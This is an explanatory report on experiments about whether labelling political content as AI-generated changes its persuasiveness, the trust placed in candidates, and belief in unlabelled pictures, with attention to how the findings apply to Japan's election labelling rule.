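Telling people that AI wrote an argument seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Since 92% of people believed the label, doubt about it doesn't explain the result.

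In a British experiment on text, an AI label also made information seem less accurate without reducing support for the policy the information promoted, according to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). The Debrief reported that in another test of text, with more than 400 people, an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. The effect of Japan's labels can't be predicted directly from any of these results, because the rule exempts text. A fake video works by appearing to be evidence, whereas people can assess a written argument without knowing who wrote it.

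Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own deepfakes so that no participant would have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe, and in another, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and the rest read nothing.

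The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave something in the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Official, 275 Americans | Influencer, 223 Britons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
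| Real video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% | Not tested |

In the bribery experiment, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Disbelief in the warning explains at most part of the remaining influence. Of the 47 people who saw either warning before the deepfake and agreed that it was fake, 21 still relied on the confession to find the official guilty.

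These percentages are imprecise because each group had only 34 to 60 participants. The people who confessed were also fictional, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this could explain some of the influence. Voters usually know more about a real candidate, including her party and record, and could use that knowledge to dismiss a fake or to find it believable.

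Later studies found similar results. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, published in August 2026, describes two experiments using a deepfake of a witness accusing someone. A specific warning made the video seem less reliable but only partly reduced judgements of guilt. Undermining the witness's credibility as well did not make the warning more effective. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes of politicians reduced support for them even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

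### Trust in the candidate

A label can affect both the candidate who publishes the AI material and the candidate it attacks. Researchers at New York University examined both effects in 2024 by showing more than 1,000 people advertisements by fictional candidates, some with disclaimers based on state laws. Michigan's disclaimer said that the video had been "manipulated by technical means and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", while Florida's said only that it was made wholly or partly with generative AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

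In a study led by Scott Babwah Brennen, people rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their advertisements carried a disclaimer. In attack advertisements, the label hurt the sponsor more than the target. He said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates* (2024) that the effects were clearest among voters from the candidate's own party, whom such advertisements often aim to mobilise.

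A later experiment suggests that the disclaimer causes some of this distrust. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants produced two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with ordinary footage and one with an AI-made voice and facial expressions. Some viewers saw the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, reported that the notice increased mistrust even when the advertisement contained no AI. Political consultants have a commercial interest in avoiding disclaimers, but the result is consistent with the university's. The word "manipulated", which a Japanese campaign doesn't have to use, may have added to the effect.

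This gives candidates a reason to leave labels off. A candidate who labels an honest picture of a planned park may lose some trust, while a rival who omits the label avoids that loss unless someone finds out. The loss of trust could still be useful if it discourages campaigns from making fake attack videos, but it also affects harmless uses, and only by people who comply.

A warning also does not fully protect the target. In an earlier experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky with 175 Americans, some participants saw the bribery deepfake after a specific warning, and others saw a version with the confession drowned out. The first group rated the official's unsuitability for a public position at 1.45 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the second group rated it at 0.13. A candidate may therefore be better off in a labelled attack video than in an unlabelled one, but worse off than if nobody had made the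 video.

### Trust in pictures without a label

When some AI pictures carry labels, viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. For example, a voter might scroll past 100 realistic campaign pictures, of which 60 are real photographs, 30 are harmless AI scenes and ten are AI fakes intended to deceive. Honest campaigns might label 20 of the harmless scenes, while nobody labels the fakes.

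| Kind of picture | Among all 100 | Among the 80 without a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photograph | 60 (60%) | 60 (75%) |
| Harmless AI scene | 30 (30%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Deceptive AI fake | 10 (10%) | 10 (12.5%) |

The voter is right that an unlabelled picture is more likely to be real than one picked at random from all 100. But if she assumes that every unlabelled picture is real, she will be wrong about 20 of them, including all ten fakes. The fakes also make up a slightly larger share of the unlabelled pictures than of all 100, because only harmless pictures were labelled.

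The German experiment measured this effect directly by labelling only three of the six AI images shown to the two groups that saw labels. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the drop for labelled ones. The increase was clearer for real photographs, where the extra trust was justified, than for unlabelled AI images, where the rise could have been due to chance.

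If the estimates are taken at face value, each labelled AI image lost about eight times as much credibility as each unlabelled one gained. Labels would then reduce overall belief in AI images if more than about one in nine carried one. But this calculation assumes that the gain for unlabelled images stays the same however many labels people see, and it gives equal weight to a picture of a planned park and a faked picture of a bribe. If campaigns label the park pictures and nobody labels the faked bribes, the only effect on the fakes is that people believe them slightly more.

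Other experiments have had mixed results on how much this matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall effect, because two reactions cancelled out. People took a missing label as a sign of authenticity, but seeing labelled AI images made them more suspicious in general. The balance could shift if voters come to expect labels on all AI material.

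Labels may also make real photographs with false captions more believable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when labels were in use, people became more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made, unlabelled images. In Japan, labels on other posts could make voters more likely to believe a post that passes off real riot photographs as pictures of a rival's rally.

Warning voters that many AI pictures have no label may not stop them from placing extra trust in unlabelled pictures. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes earlier research in which only some items carried warnings, and the extra trust in unmarked items persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy.

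### How well the results apply to Japan

The Tokyo experiment is the only one of these that included Japanese viewers, but its main results combine all five countries. Japanese viewers generally rated the videos as less accurate than Americans did. If they start out more sceptical, a label can't reduce their belief as much, so effect sizes measured in America may not apply to Japan.

A Japanese survey shows how readily voters can believe false claims, although it did not test labels or focus on AI. Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University questioned 1,793 voters just after the lower house election of February 2026. About half had come across at least one of five claims confirmed to be false, and about 80% of those voters believed them, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). The most widely known claim was that foreign investors had caused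 the rise in condominium prices. Of the people who had come across it, 89.6% believed it, though some may have done so already.

Of the respondents, 32.7% said they had come across false claims on television and 20% on social media. Many false claims therefore reach voters as speech or text, through channels the labelling duty does not cover.

The foreign experiments differ in how closely they match the rule.

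| Experiment | Closest match to Japan's rule | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shibuya's laboratory | A small AI label on video, with Japanese viewers | The videos presented general claims, not candidates' campaigns |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Realistic fake video of an official | A full-sentence warning before the video, much stronger than the rule requires |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | The "AI-generated" label on realistic images | Every image was misleading, and many were not about politics |
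| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Mostly political images, only some with labels | Still images only, and mostly young participants |
| New York University, 2024 | Campaign video with a disclaimer like Florida's | Fictional candidates in American-style advertisements |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Political persuasion | Text, which the rule exempts |

Under Article 142-5, the person who posts the picture provides the notice, whereas the warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments seemed to come from a social media platform. Viewers might find a campaign's own admission easier to believe, since the campaign gains nothing by inventing it. They might also take it as a sign of honesty, which could offset some of the lost trust. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing how the source of a warning affects trust in it.

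Most of these experiments also measured reactions within minutes, in a single session. Voters in April 2027 may see labels every day for two weeks, and some will remember a fake long after forgetting its label. Shibuya's laboratory lists long-term effects and warning fatigue among the questions that still need testing.
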